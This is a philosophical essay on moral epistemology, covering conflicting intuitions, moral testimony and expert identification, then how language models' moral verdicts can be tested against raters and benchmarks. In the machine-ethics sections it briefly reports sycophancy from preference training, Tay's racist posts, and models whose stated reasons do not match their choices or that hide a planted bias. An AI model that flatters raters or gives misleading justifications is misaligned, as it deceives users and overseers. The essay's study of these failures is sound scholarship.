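Suppose Agnes believes that we should always save the greater number of people when we can. She also believes that it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. She is 80 per cent sure of the principle and 85 per cent sure of the verdict. Since they can't both be true, her confidence in the two should add up to no more than 100 per cent, but it adds up to 165. She has to lower her confidence in the principle, the verdict or both, and the laws of probability don't determine which.

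If she uses Singer's filter, she will distrust the verdict because it is an intuition about a particular case. She may also suspect that she is responding to the physical effort of pushing someone, which Jaggar and Tobin list among the apparently irrelevant influences on people's intuitions. If she stays 80 per cent sure of the principle, she can be at most 20 per cent sure of the verdict, so she should conclude that pushing the man is probably right.

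If she follows McMahan, she will treat the footbridge case as a test of the principle. She should not have been so sure of the principle before trying it on cases like this. If she stays 85 per cent sure of the verdict, she can be at most 15 per cent sure of the principle. She should then conclude that pushing the man is probably wrong, and look for a narrower principle that explains when we may sacrifice one person to save five. She started with the same beliefs both times and changed only the filter.

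The other filters don't clearly settle the conflict. Agnes can hold both beliefs calmly and with nothing to gain. She is slightly more confident of the verdict, but that might be due to the order in which she considered the cases. Public opinion was strongly against pushing in one of the two trolley studies in the earlier table and almost evenly divided in the other. Huemer thinks theories that judge acts by their consequences will probably satisfy formal constraints better than their rivals, which would support the principle, but he leaves this for future work.

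If Agnes rejected Singer's filter because it implies that she should push the man, she would be relying on the verdict she was using the filter to assess.

### What supports a filter?

Agnes needs some other reason to prefer one filter, and we can ask what supports that reason too. If the reason is moral, for example that everyone affected deserves a hearing, then it is one of the judgments she wanted a filter to assess. She could assess it with another filter, but that filter would also need support.

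She might instead appeal to good procedure and recommend whatever helps people think clearly about any subject, such as staying calm, avoiding contradictions and listening to objections. Greta accepts this advice and already follows it.

Agnes could also use empirical evidence about where a judgment came from, but she then has to explain why judgments from that source are likely to be false. As Berker argued against Greene and Singer, this usually takes a moral premise about which features of a case matter. Contradictions don't require such a premise, so the ten islands give Greta a reason for doubt that she can't dismiss just by rejecting Agnes's morality. But contradictions only put an upper limit on how reliable people are, so they can't show Agnes that her own judgments are reliable.

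At some point Agnes will run out of reasons. McMahan faces a similar difficulty when he asks why we should trust the principles that reflective equilibrium leads us to. One answer, he says, is that they are ultimate and there is "nowhere deeper to go". He finds this unsatisfying but thinks it may be true. It would be easier to accept if the deepest principles were obvious, but he says the principles philosophers have proposed to explain the difference between killing and letting die are much less plausible than the verdicts they are supposed to explain.

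Agnes may still be entitled to stop there. Alston argued that some conditions for justification must be enough if they hold, even if no one has shown that they do. If so, a filter could make her judgments more reliable even if she could not defend it to Greta. But Greta can also trace her verdicts to a principle she has no deeper reason for, namely that ancestry determines who counts.

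## When can we take someone else's word on a moral question?

Agnes doesn't have to settle every moral question by herself. Suppose her aunt has died and left a box of diaries, and Agnes can't decide whether she may read them. She asks her friend Ruth, who says reading them would be wrong. Ruth's answer is moral testimony if Agnes takes it as a reason to believe the same. If Ruth is a better judge of such questions than Agnes, Agnes could benefit from Ruth's judgment without first finding the right filter for her own.

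How much Ruth's answer should count depends on how reliable she is. If Agnes starts out undecided and Ruth gets 90 per cent of questions like this right, Agnes can be 90 per cent confident that she shouldn't read the diaries. If Ruth does no better than chance, Agnes should stay undecided. If Ruth gets only 10 per cent right, Agnes should lean towards reading them. But Agnes's evidence of Ruth's reliability is mostly that Ruth's moral judgments have looked right to Agnes.

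Agnes has better evidence about her mechanic. She knows nothing about engines, but her car wouldn't start yesterday and it starts now that he has worked on it. When he says it also needs a new belt, she has good reason to believe him.

### Cognitive islands

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks when a novice can identify experts, starting from Alvin Goldman's suggestion that she look at their track records. A novice listening to two climatologists can't follow their statistics, and the better debater may not be the better scientist, but she may be able to see how their past answers turned out. Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if an average adult can recognise success in it. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target, and nobody needs aerodynamics to notice that planes rarely crash. In a "subtle" field, telling good work from bad takes expertise. Nguyen admits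 that he can't distinguish a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated nonsense.

A novice can still have reason to trust a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors work. A cognitive island is a field with no test that a novice can use and no link to another field that has one. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are plausible examples, though he doesn't try to prove it. An immoral person wouldn't recognise a morally sensitive person's good advice as good, and no non-moral field seems to depend on moral results the way engineering depends on physics.

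Testing a moral adviser by what happens to the people who follow her advice relies on a moral premise. If Ruth tells a man to apologise to his brother, and both are happier a year later, this counts in her favour only if advice that makes people happier tends to be right. That premise is modest, but it has exceptions. Returning a lost wallet is right, for example, but it leaves the person who returns it poorer. Greta would also do well on this test, because her advice about outsiders doesn't harm her neighbours, and the people it would harm don't live on the island.

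### Recognising a moral expert

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that these difficulties make moral experts useless. As Nguyen presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral expert is someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice.
2. Only someone with moral expertise can tell whether moral advice is correct.
3. So people without moral expertise can't identify moral experts.
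4. People with moral expertise don't need advice from other experts.
5. So nobody who needs a moral expert can find one.

Asking the adviser for her reasons doesn't help, because it also takes moral expertise to tell good moral reasons from bad ones.

Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete moral novice, and that experts need each other, just as trained musicians ask other musicians which records to buy. In one of his examples, a teacher must decide immediately whether to report a student for plagiarism. The teacher's friend Samantha almost always reaches the same moral conclusions as he does, but she reaches them in moments and he takes a month, so he follows her advice. In another example, someone hurt by his spouse's remark wonders whether he is being oversensitive, and asks a perceptive friend, who thinks the remark was malicious. Her judgment gives him reason to be more confident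 in the view he already had.

Nguyen argues that Agnes can discover that Ruth is the better judge by considering how they came to agree, as well as how often they agree. If Agnes considered only how often they agree, every disagreement would seem to be Ruth's mistake. But Ruth may keep raising arguments that Agnes hadn't thought of, and Agnes may usually end up thinking that her own first view was naive. Or Ruth may be able to explain intuitions that Agnes has but can't put into words. Either would be a reason for Agnes to think that Ruth understands more than she does. However, Greta's teachers could have impressed Greta in the same way, by explaining her intuitions about ancestry better than she could.

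Nguyen's most ambitious example involves a man who knows he tends to miss racial insensitivity. His friend Jed, whose moral judgment he otherwise trusts, tells him that his Halloween costume is offensive. He can't see why, but he goes as Thor instead. Deferring to Jed makes sense if people who judge well on other moral questions tend to judge well about race too. Nguyen thinks the parts of morality are closely enough connected for this to hold, and often they probably are. Greta is an exception, so someone who tested her on theft and promises and then took her word about outsiders would make a terrible mistake.

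Sarah McGrath has a different worry, that we have no independent check on moral expertise, nothing like an eye test. Nguyen points out that such a check would have to be a method that people on both sides of a dispute could accept, not just one that helps Agnes find an adviser for herself. He calls this a public licence, and he thinks none is possible if morality is a cognitive island and people disagree about it a lot. Agnes may have found a good adviser in Ruth, but she can't expect Greta to accept Ruth as a judge between them.

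According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, McGrath infers that we should treat everyone as a peer on moral matters and combines this with the Equal Weight View. Ben Sherman replies in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that some people, such as supporters of marriage equality and gender equality, can reasonably claim to be better placed than their opponents on particular issues. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that moral deference looks suspicious because it often looks like giving up one's own view for that of a peer, who is no more likely to be right. If this explanation is correct, it would not be strange for Agnes to defer to Ruth if she had good evidence that Ruth was the better judge.

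### Agreeing 82 per cent of the time

Suppose Agnes and Ruth separately answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about how to treat outsiders. Each gets 90 per cent right, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. Since each question has only two possible answers, they also agree when they are both wrong, so they agree on 82 per cent in total.

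Greta and her neighbour Hanna answer the same questions, and each gets 10 per cent right. If their errors are independent too, they are both right on 1 per cent and both wrong on 81 per cent, so they also agree on 82 per cent. In general, if a listener has truth ratio *a* and her adviser has truth ratio *b*,

P(they agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Replacing *a* with 1 − *a* and *b* with 1 − *b* swaps the two terms and leaves the total unchanged. So two people would agree just as often if each were wrong as often as they are now right. To work out Ruth's truth ratio from how often they agree, Agnes would need to know her own, which she has been unable to measure. Asking a third person wouldn't help, because making the same replacement for all three leaves the rate of agreement between every pair unchanged.

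Agreement will reassure both pairs, but the probability that they are right is about 99 per cent (0.81/0.82) when Agnes and Ruth agree and about 1 per cent when Greta and Hanna agree.

The same arithmetic shows how people might choose advisers. Suppose a listener has two candidates, one who gets 90 per cent of such questions right and one who gets 10 per cent right, but she doesn't know which is which. She compares their answers with her own on many questions, then defers to whichever agreed with her more often. The table assumes that people's errors are independent, but people with the same teachers would tend to make the same errors.

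| Listener's own truth ratio | Agreement with the 90% adviser | Agreement with the 10% adviser | Truth ratio after deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 18% | 90% |
| 60% | 58% | 42% | 90% |
| 40% | 42% | 58% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% | 82% | 10% |

Someone who starts at 60 per cent gains a lot from this procedure, while someone who starts at 40 per cent loses a lot. Nguyen similarly concludes that a person with a moderately reliable moral sense may well pick a good adviser and improve, whereas a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably pick someone who makes him worse.

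Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber. Anyone is at risk of one if she uses her own judgment to choose the experts she relies on to check that judgment, and has no other way to tell whether she or they have gone wrong. One of his examples is a man who admires pick-up artists, takes them as moral guides, and learns from them to lie to and manipulate women. This kind of echo chamber can form without dishonesty or laziness, unlike those that arise because someone deliberately teaches an audience to distrust outside sources, or because the audience would rather be comfortable than right. Greta might look conscientiously for the wisest person she can find, and choose a neighbour who has thought even harder than she has about why ancestry matters.

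Most of us are poor judges of our own conduct, and Nguyen thinks that if our friends are morally trustworthy, we can take some comfort when none of them complains. Greta's friends never complain about how she speaks of outsiders, so even their silence can reassure her.

Listening to everybody equally does not necessarily offer an escape. Nguyen discusses computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people let everyone influence them. This helped only if more confident people were assumed to be more often correct. Otherwise, it spread the most deeply entrenched beliefs. Such a process would favor the beliefs of the islanders, who are very confident.

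### A reason to reconsider

Perhaps Agnes should never form a moral belief on Ruth's word, but may use it to check a belief she already has. Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore this proposal in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*. They begin with two history professors, Able and Mable, who have read the same books about the princes in the Tower. Mable thinks Richard III didn't kill the princes, and Able tells her that he did. He offers no new evidence about Richard, but his disagreement is some evidence that Mable has misjudged the evidence she has. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, and it might lead her to be less confident or suspend judgment.

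The proposal would be compatible with several common objections to moral deference. Suppose Karen believes, only because her partner says so, that euthanasia is sometimes permissible. Critics complain that she doesn't grasp why it is permissible, that she lacks the feelings that should accompany a moral belief, or that she has handed control of her moral outlook to someone else. Lee and colleagues argue that none of these complaints clearly applies to someone who merely becomes less sure of a view she reached herself. Such a person acquires no new moral belief, and paying attention to signs that her judgment has gone wrong seems to be a way of thinking for herself.

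This seems right, but it doesn't remove the condition on reliability. In these examples, the listener has no reason to think either person is the better judge. If Agnes has such a reason, or can't tell, she still has to decide whether the disagreement counts against her own judgment or the speaker's.

Lee and colleagues also suggest, tentatively, that a speaker's conduct matters. In their example, Sally and Bertie are equally reliable on moral questions and both say that eating meat is wrong, but Sally never eats it, while Bertie lives on steak and invests in factory farming. Lee and colleagues think Sally's word should count for more, perhaps because moral inquiry aims at getting people to act rightly together, and someone who heeds Bertie does nothing to bring their conduct into line. But if the two are equally reliable, Bertie's word is just as good evidence that eating meat is wrong,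 though the point about conduct may be a reason to prefer Sally's company. In real life, we would probably discount Bertie's word because his conduct would make us doubt that he meant it.

An adviser who isn't reliable can still help by offering an argument. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, argues that moral philosophers can be useful by drawing out valid implications, even if they are no more reliable than other people about moral questions. Ruth might remind Agnes that she was furious when her sister read her letters, and ask what makes the diaries different. Agnes can see for herself that the question is a good one, and she could learn as much from it if Greta had asked. Either way, she wouldn't be taking anyone's word that reading the diaries is wrong.

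### Good signs and good people

Some qualities of a good moral adviser are easier to check. If Agnes, now a landlord herself, wants advice about a tenant's deposit, she should ask someone who has no flat to let and knows how much a carpet normally wears in three years. She can check both without making a moral judgment about deposits. When moral mistakes come from ignorance or self-interest, knowing the facts and having no stake are good reasons to prefer one adviser to another. But they don't distinguish Ruth from Greta, who meets both conditions. General intelligence doesn't distinguish them either. Nguyen cites Julia Driver's observation that it is not closely related to moral expertise.

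Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, recommends that philosophers collect the views of moral exemplars, people of outstanding virtue, and give those views more weight than their own. Philosophers usually test theories against their own intuitions, but many philosophers have had serious moral failings. Arridge quotes racist remarks by Hume and Kant as examples. The argument relies partly on studies showing that experts at chess, radiology and determining the sex of chicks make more accurate snap judgments than novices do. Arridge infers that expertise generally improves intuition, sees no good reason to make an exception for morality, and argues that moral experts are virtuous people.

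The comparison is encouraging, but chess players win or lose games and chicks grow up to be hens or cockerels, so researchers could find out who the experts were and which judgments were correct. To establish the same connection in morality, they would already need to know some of the right answers.

Arridge's reply to Cholbi is more persuasive. Recognising an expert is often easier than being one. Someone who speaks no Spanish can usually tell a fluent speaker from a beginner, and someone who can't lay bricks can pick out a skilled bricklayer by watching people work. Arridge thinks that even a moral novice can recognise Otto Springer, who risked his life to save strangers from the Holocaust, as an exemplar.

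This can help Agnes even if she is no better at identifying good people than at answering other moral questions. Arridge imagines someone who has a weak intuition that it is permissible to eat sardines and a strong one that Gladys is a moral exemplar. If Gladys says that eating sardines is wrong, her word may outweigh the weak intuition. Similarly, Agnes may be unsure about the diaries but very sure that Ruth is a good person. She would still be relying on her own moral judgment, but on one she has more reason to trust, provided that her confidence is a reasonable guide to when she is right.

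Greta might think Springer brave, but she would not choose him, because he risked his life for people who, in her view, have no moral claims on anyone. She would be more impressed by an islander who went hungry in a famine so that her neighbours' children could eat. That islander probably agrees with Greta about outsiders. Arridge accepts that people need some basic moral competence to recognise an exemplar, so the method is most useful to people whose moral views are already roughly right.

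### Could testimony be the foundation?

So far, Agnes has needed some reason to trust Ruth before taking her word, but people often believe speakers without one. Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, gives the example of a young child whose teacher tells her that Jupiter is the largest planet. The child knows nothing about the teacher's reliability, yet she seems justified in believing it. Adults who ask strangers for directions are in a similar position. Jones (2025) thinks that moral testimony can work similarly. In an example he adapts from Karen Jones, a man on a hiring committee learns from his female colleagues that some applicants are sexist, though he can't detect the signs they notice.

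If speakers deserve trust by default, Agnes may believe Ruth without first checking that Ruth is reliable. But if Ruth and Greta give opposite answers, Agnes can't use default trust to decide whom to believe. A child who heard one of them say that outsiders matter and the other say that they don't would have the same initial reason to believe each.

Jones goes much further and considers whether testimony could be the only basic source of justification for moral beliefs. On this view, which he calls testimonial foundationalism, being told that something is wrong justifies a person in believing it, and every other justified moral belief ultimately depends on what someone has said. He claims only that philosophers have dismissed the view too quickly, not that it is true. One attraction is that nobody doubts that testimony exists, whereas some philosophers, including Williamson, doubt that intuitions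 are anything more than inclinations to believe.

Jones's more interesting argument is about child prodigies. Some children have done mathematics at the level of highly trained adults, but no child has written a great work of moral philosophy, and we don't ask children for moral advice. He thinks we should expect some moral prodigies if people can learn moral truths by intuition, as they may learn mathematical ones, but not if they have to learn them from other people. An intuitionist could reply that moral judgment takes experience, for example of grief or of looking after someone. Children rarely make good diplomats either, but we don't conclude that diplomats can learn their trade only from what others tell them.

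An obvious objection is that the first person to make a moral claim couldn't have heard it from anyone else. Jones imagines a cave dweller, Ugg, who tells Grugg that it is wrong to harm other cave dwellers. Nobody had told Ugg this, so on Jones's view he wasn't justified in believing it, and it may seem that he had no justification to give Grugg. Jones replies with an example from Jennifer Lackey. A teacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately from the best evidence, and her pupils can come to know that it is true although she doesn't believe it. In another of Lackey's cases, a man sees a tree in a park after someone has wrongly told him that surgery makes him hallucinate trees. He isn't justified in believing that the tree is there, but a friend who knows nothing of this can learn about the tree from him. If testimony can produce justification that the speaker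 lacks, Grugg can be justified in believing what Ugg tells him even if Ugg isn't.

These examples show that a speaker can pass on a truth without being justified in believing it. But the teacher relied on other people's evidence, and the man in the park really saw a tree, so neither case explains how Ugg came to be right. Jones accepts that Ugg must be reliable for his listeners to have moral knowledge, but says that every theory of moral knowledge has to explain reliability. He would let the defender of testimony use an existing explanation, such as Enoch's.

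Jones also considers what he calls justification laundering. Suppose Greta has no justification for some claim about outsiders, but tells it to Hanna, who later repeats it to her. On Jones's view, Greta now seems to have a justification she lacked before. He replies that rival views have similar problems. Under coherentism, for example, someone with conflicting beliefs could become justified by dropping one at random. The comparison is fair, but it gives us no reason to think Greta's claim is more likely to be true after Hanna repeats it.

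Jones thinks that moral epistemology contains two separate projects, one about what justifies moral beliefs and the other about whether those beliefs reliably match the truth. On his account, testimony can justify a moral belief even if the speaker is unreliable, but moral knowledge does require reliability. The first children born on Greta's island were therefore justified in believing the founders, who told them that outsiders don't matter. A child in Agnes's town whose mother tells her the opposite is justified in the same way, and whether she also knows it depends partly on the reliability of the people who passed the belief down to her.

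## How could the moral verdicts of a machine be checked?

Instead of asking Ruth, Agnes could type her question about the diaries into a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to write replies. Many people already take moral advice from such programs. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that moderation systems also use them to decide what people may post online. If the program replied that reading the diaries would be wrong, Agnes would want to know how often it gets such questions right.

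A machine-ethics system is a program that issues moral verdicts or acts on them. Its designers have had to check its verdicts against people's moral judgments, because nobody can test it in quite the way a hospital can test a program that reads X-rays, by comparing its diagnoses with what surgeons later find.

### Where designers find an answer key

Machine ethics is older than language models. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 systems that researchers had built or described in enough detail to be built. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson took their verdicts from professional ethicists. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) explains that the ethicists used their intuitions to judge how far each option in a particular case satisfied or violated certain duties, and which option was preferable.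 A learning program then looked for a general principle that fitted these verdicts, much as Rawls had looked for principles that fitted the verdicts of competent judges. To justify this approach, the Andersons quoted the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are to ethics what sense perceptions are to science.

The Delphi system learned from a crowd instead. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Its judgments on new examples counted as correct if they matched the crowd's, and 92.8 per cent did, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, then a leading language model. Jiang and colleagues cite Rawls's 1951 procedure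 as their framework and say that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people would judge. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites a finding that Delphi's principles fit liberal Western views, such as putting autonomy before community.

Developers commonly train language models on raters' preferences. Raters rank several replies to the same question, a second program learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the model until its replies get high predicted rankings. One danger is sycophancy, in which a model produces replies that please raters at the expense of the truth.

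Another method starts from stated principles. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) describes how the company Anthropic has done this with a written "constitution" that draws on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The model criticises and revises its own replies using the constitution, and is then trained on the preferences of another model that applies the same document. This requires fewer human ratings, but people still had to decide what to put in the constitution.

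Kim and colleagues give two examples of how a machine's behaviour depends on the people it learns from. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and posted racist and misogynistic remarks after some of them did. A robotic wheelchair learned from pedestrians to keep to the right. The wheelchair did better because the people it imitated behaved better, but a designer who chooses those people for that reason has already made a moral judgment.

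### What a score of 95 per cent means

Suppose a panel of raters answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions and gets 90 right. A machine agrees with the raters on 95 of the questions and disagrees on 5. If the raters were wrong about all 5, the machine's truth ratio is 95 per cent. If they were right about all 5, it is 85 per cent. We can't tell from the agreement score alone where in this range the machine falls.

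More generally, if the raters' truth ratio is *r* and the machine disagrees with them on a share *d* of the questions, the machine's truth ratio lies between *r* − *d* and *r* + *d*, as long as *d* is no larger than either the raters' share of right answers or their share of wrong ones. The table gives examples for raters who are right 90 per cent of the time.

| What the machine does | Matches the raters | Truth ratio |
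|---|---|---|
| Copies every answer | 100% | 90% |
| Corrects 5 of the raters' 10 mistakes | 95% | 95% |
| Copies their mistakes and adds 5 of its own | 95% | 85% |
| Corrects all 10 mistakes | 90% | 100% |
| Copies their mistakes and adds 10 of its own | 90% | 80% |

If developers score a machine by how often it agrees with human raters, a machine that makes no mistakes will score lower than one that copies the raters. It may score no higher than a machine that makes twice as many mistakes as the raters do. Training a machine to maximise this score therefore rewards it for repeating the raters' mistakes.

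The score is still useful if the raters are accurate enough. Suppose, as a simplification, that all of Delphi's test questions had yes-or-no answers, and that the raters were right about 90 per cent of them. Delphi's truth ratio would then have been between about 83 and 97 per cent, and GPT-3's between about 50 and 70 per cent. Under the same yes-or-no simplification, Delphi must have been more accurate than GPT-3 if the raters were right more than about 84 per cent of the time.

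If we don't know how reliable the raters are, however, the score measures only how often the machine agrees with them. Suppose Greta's neighbours get 10 per cent of questions about outsiders right. A machine that agrees with them on 95 per cent of those questions gets between 5 and 15 per cent right. A machine that got every question right would agree with them on only 10 per cent, so they would probably conclude that it was broken.

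On many questions the raters also disagree with one another. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models' judgments of real-life dilemmas with people's. The models matched people's judgments when most people agreed, but when people were divided, the models did not reproduce the range of opinion, tended towards the majority view, and relied on fewer values than people did.

This could mislead Agnes if she wanted to know what people think about diaries, but a model can reproduce the range of opinion without being right. Suppose 60 per cent of people answer yes to each of a hundred questions. If the majority is always right, a model that always answers yes gets every question right, while one that answers yes 60 per cent of the time gets 60 per cent right. If the majority is always wrong, the first model gets none right and the second gets 40 per cent. According to *Position*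 (2026), a review of tests of AI moral reasoning, existing benchmarks mainly measure whether models reproduce the distribution of human values and do little to test whether they apply moral principles correctly.

### How reliable are the people who write the key?

To use the calculation, we need to know how often the raters are right. Kim and colleagues argue that we can't find this out for the Andersons' ethicists in any way that would help. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

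1. The method assumes that ethicists' intuitions usually conform to valid ethical principles, or at least do so more than other people's.
2. To check this, we would have to identify the valid principles independently of what the ethicists think.
3. If we could do that, we might as well give the principles to the machine and leave out the ethicists.

They add that the evidence we have is discouraging, because ethicists often disagree and experiments suggest their intuitions differ little from other people's.

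Step 3 is too quick. A shopkeeper can test a new scale with a few known weights and then use it to weigh everything else. Similarly, if we knew a few moral principles, we could find out which ethicists respect them and ask those ethicists about harder cases. This assumes that people who do well on the known questions also do well on the others, which is often reasonable but fails for Greta. Step 2 is harder to answer if morality is what Nguyen calls a cognitive island.

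Kim and colleagues propose that designers start from three principles, about generalisation, maximising utility and respecting autonomy. They think philosophers can derive such principles by reasoning about the nature of action. The machine would then use observation to determine whether an action meets the principles' conditions. This keeps questions of value apart from questions of fact, but people still need some way to tell whether they have the right principles. Greta, for example, would accept a principle of respecting autonomy but apply it only to islanders.

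In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) raises a different objection, about the questions. His main example is the Moral Machine, a website that asked people what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. It had collected nearly 40 million data points when its creators published their results in 2018. Some of the creators then proposed that cars could make ethical decisions by aggregating people's answers. LaCroix objects that anyone who uses these answers to test a machine is using survey data as a proxy for moral facts.

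He also thinks that testing machines on dilemmas is a category mistake, because dilemmas are designed to have no right answers. Philosophers use them to find out which features of a case affect our intuitions. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a discussion of abortion. LaCroix thinks the problem supports only the conditional conclusion that if you have certain intuitions about the cases, then a certain principle explains them.

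LaCroix is right about the survey data, but he doesn't need to claim that dilemmas have no right answers. A moral realist will say that pushing the man off the footbridge is either permissible or not, even if nobody knows which. Our not knowing would be enough to make it a bad test question. A tester could avoid the problem by using easy questions, such as whether it is permissible to torture a child for fun. A machine that got these wrong would be unfit to advise anyone, but it might get them all right and still be unreliable on the questions people actually bring to it.

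LaCroix's objection also has less force against someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts and wants only to measure what people find acceptable. LaCroix accepts that survey data suit this purpose, but worries that researchers will present the result as something more. Researchers still give language models Moral Machine dilemmas, though they need not treat the public's answers as correct. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* used the dilemmas to study how patterns of judgment vary between models.

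Some writers would prevent machines from acting on their own when people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension, and that we would lose any good the machine could have done. The rule also would not restrain a machine on the island, where everyone agrees about outsiders.

### Irrelevant changes

Kilov and colleagues looked for a test that needs no answer key. They rejected using one language model to mark another's moral answers, which they compared to students marking each other's homework, because we would first need to know that the marker was good at identifying what matters morally.

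Researchers tested whether morally irrelevant changes to a case alter which features a model picks out as morally relevant. GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote 1,000 short cases involving matters such as harm, fairness and loyalty. The researchers then made noisier versions by putting an unrelated story before the case, inserting an unrelated conversation, or having GPT-5.4 add irrelevant details. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 itself, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each version.

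Another program converted the listed features into numbers that represent their meaning, so the researchers could calculate how similar two lists were. Identical lists would score 1. Lists from the plain and noisy versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, while lists from unrelated cases averaged about 0.61. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, did far worse, with scores close to those for unrelated cases in several conditions.

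Some other results are less encouraging. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar 2026) cites a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Both findings could be correct, because Kilov and colleagues compared lists of considerations, not verdicts, and a model might list the same considerations each time but weigh them differently.

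Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient. A model that produced the same vague list for every case would be perfectly stable. Their test shows only whether a model that does well on a plain case still does well when distractions are added, so they rely on earlier comparisons with human judgments for evidence that models do well on plain cases.

Deciding which details are irrelevant also takes a moral judgment. Two experts checked a sample of 30 cases and almost completely agreed that the added details made no difference, but they would not have agreed with Greta about a detail that mentioned someone's ancestry. A tester can avoid this difficulty by changing only the wording and counting contradictory verdicts, as Sinhababu does with people, but this gives only an upper limit on the truth ratio. A model with Greta's views could list ancestry as morally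 relevant in every version of a case and give the same verdict each time.

### Facts and reasons

Factual claims are easier to check. If a model's answer to Agnes is that the doctor was right to lie because bad news kills patients, she can look for evidence on whether it does. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether models can identify when more information is needed. In Agnes's case, the missing information might include whether her aunt left any instructions about the diaries. Checks like these can expose a verdict that depends on a mistake or a guess. But Greta makes no factual mistakes about outsiders, and a model could give the same verdicts as her without making any either.

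Other tests grade the reasons a model gives. *MoReBench* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral scenarios, one of which is about whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about the scenarios, such as mentioning a certain consideration or avoiding harmful advice. They gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the weights determine the reply's score.

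To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scoring both sides alike is a strength in a test of reasoning, but if only one of the two conclusions is true, someone can score just as well by arguing for the false one.

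Models tested on *MoReBench*, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than the researchers had hoped. Zhu and Lazar argue that the test underrated such models. They gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria. In a sample of 100 cases, criteria by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers had written, whereas the same models' ordinary replies had scored 68.2 to 71.9 per cent. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' sets of criteria broke the benchmark's rule about generality. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

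This is good evidence that language models can identify the considerations philosophers tend to raise. It is weaker evidence that they judge well, because much smaller models did almost as well. LLaMA 3.1 8B covered 86.2 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary replies scored only 53.5. Listing considerations may be too easy to distinguish good judges from bad ones.

Zhu and Lazar also report that the philosophers missed 2.26 times as many of the models' considerations as the models missed of theirs. GPT-5.4 helped to decide which considerations counted as missing, and its own criteria had the highest ratio, at 4.44. That may be a coincidence, but Kilov and colleagues cite evidence that models used as markers can favour their own work. A longer list also isn't always better, since Greta could lengthen Agnes's list by adding ancestry.

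We also need to know whether a model's stated reasons have anything to do with its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the explanations of 13 models by stages of moral development, which run from self-interest through group loyalty to universal principles. Almost all the explanations used the language of the highest stages, regardless of model size. Some models gave justifications that didn't fit the actions they chose.

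*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) mentions two further problems. Leading models are now more persuasive than well-prepared expert debaters, so people may not notice when a justification is bad. And when researchers have deliberately biased a model's answers, the model has sometimes defended them in its written reasoning without mentioning the bias.

These problems also affect comparisons between models and ethicists. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports a similarly favourable comparison. Such results show how good the advice seems to people, which is evidence that it is good if those people are good judges of advice. But Greta's neighbours, for example, would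 be impressed by a chatbot that agreed with her.

### Competence

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues propose testing models for moral competence as well as moral performance. A model performs well if it gives acceptable answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations. Competence is hard to test because a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing anything like it, which they call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two other difficulties from their article: a moral decision depends on many interacting considerations, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable one of its own. Haas and colleagues recommend combining tests designed to expose a model's failures with tests designed to confirm its competence.

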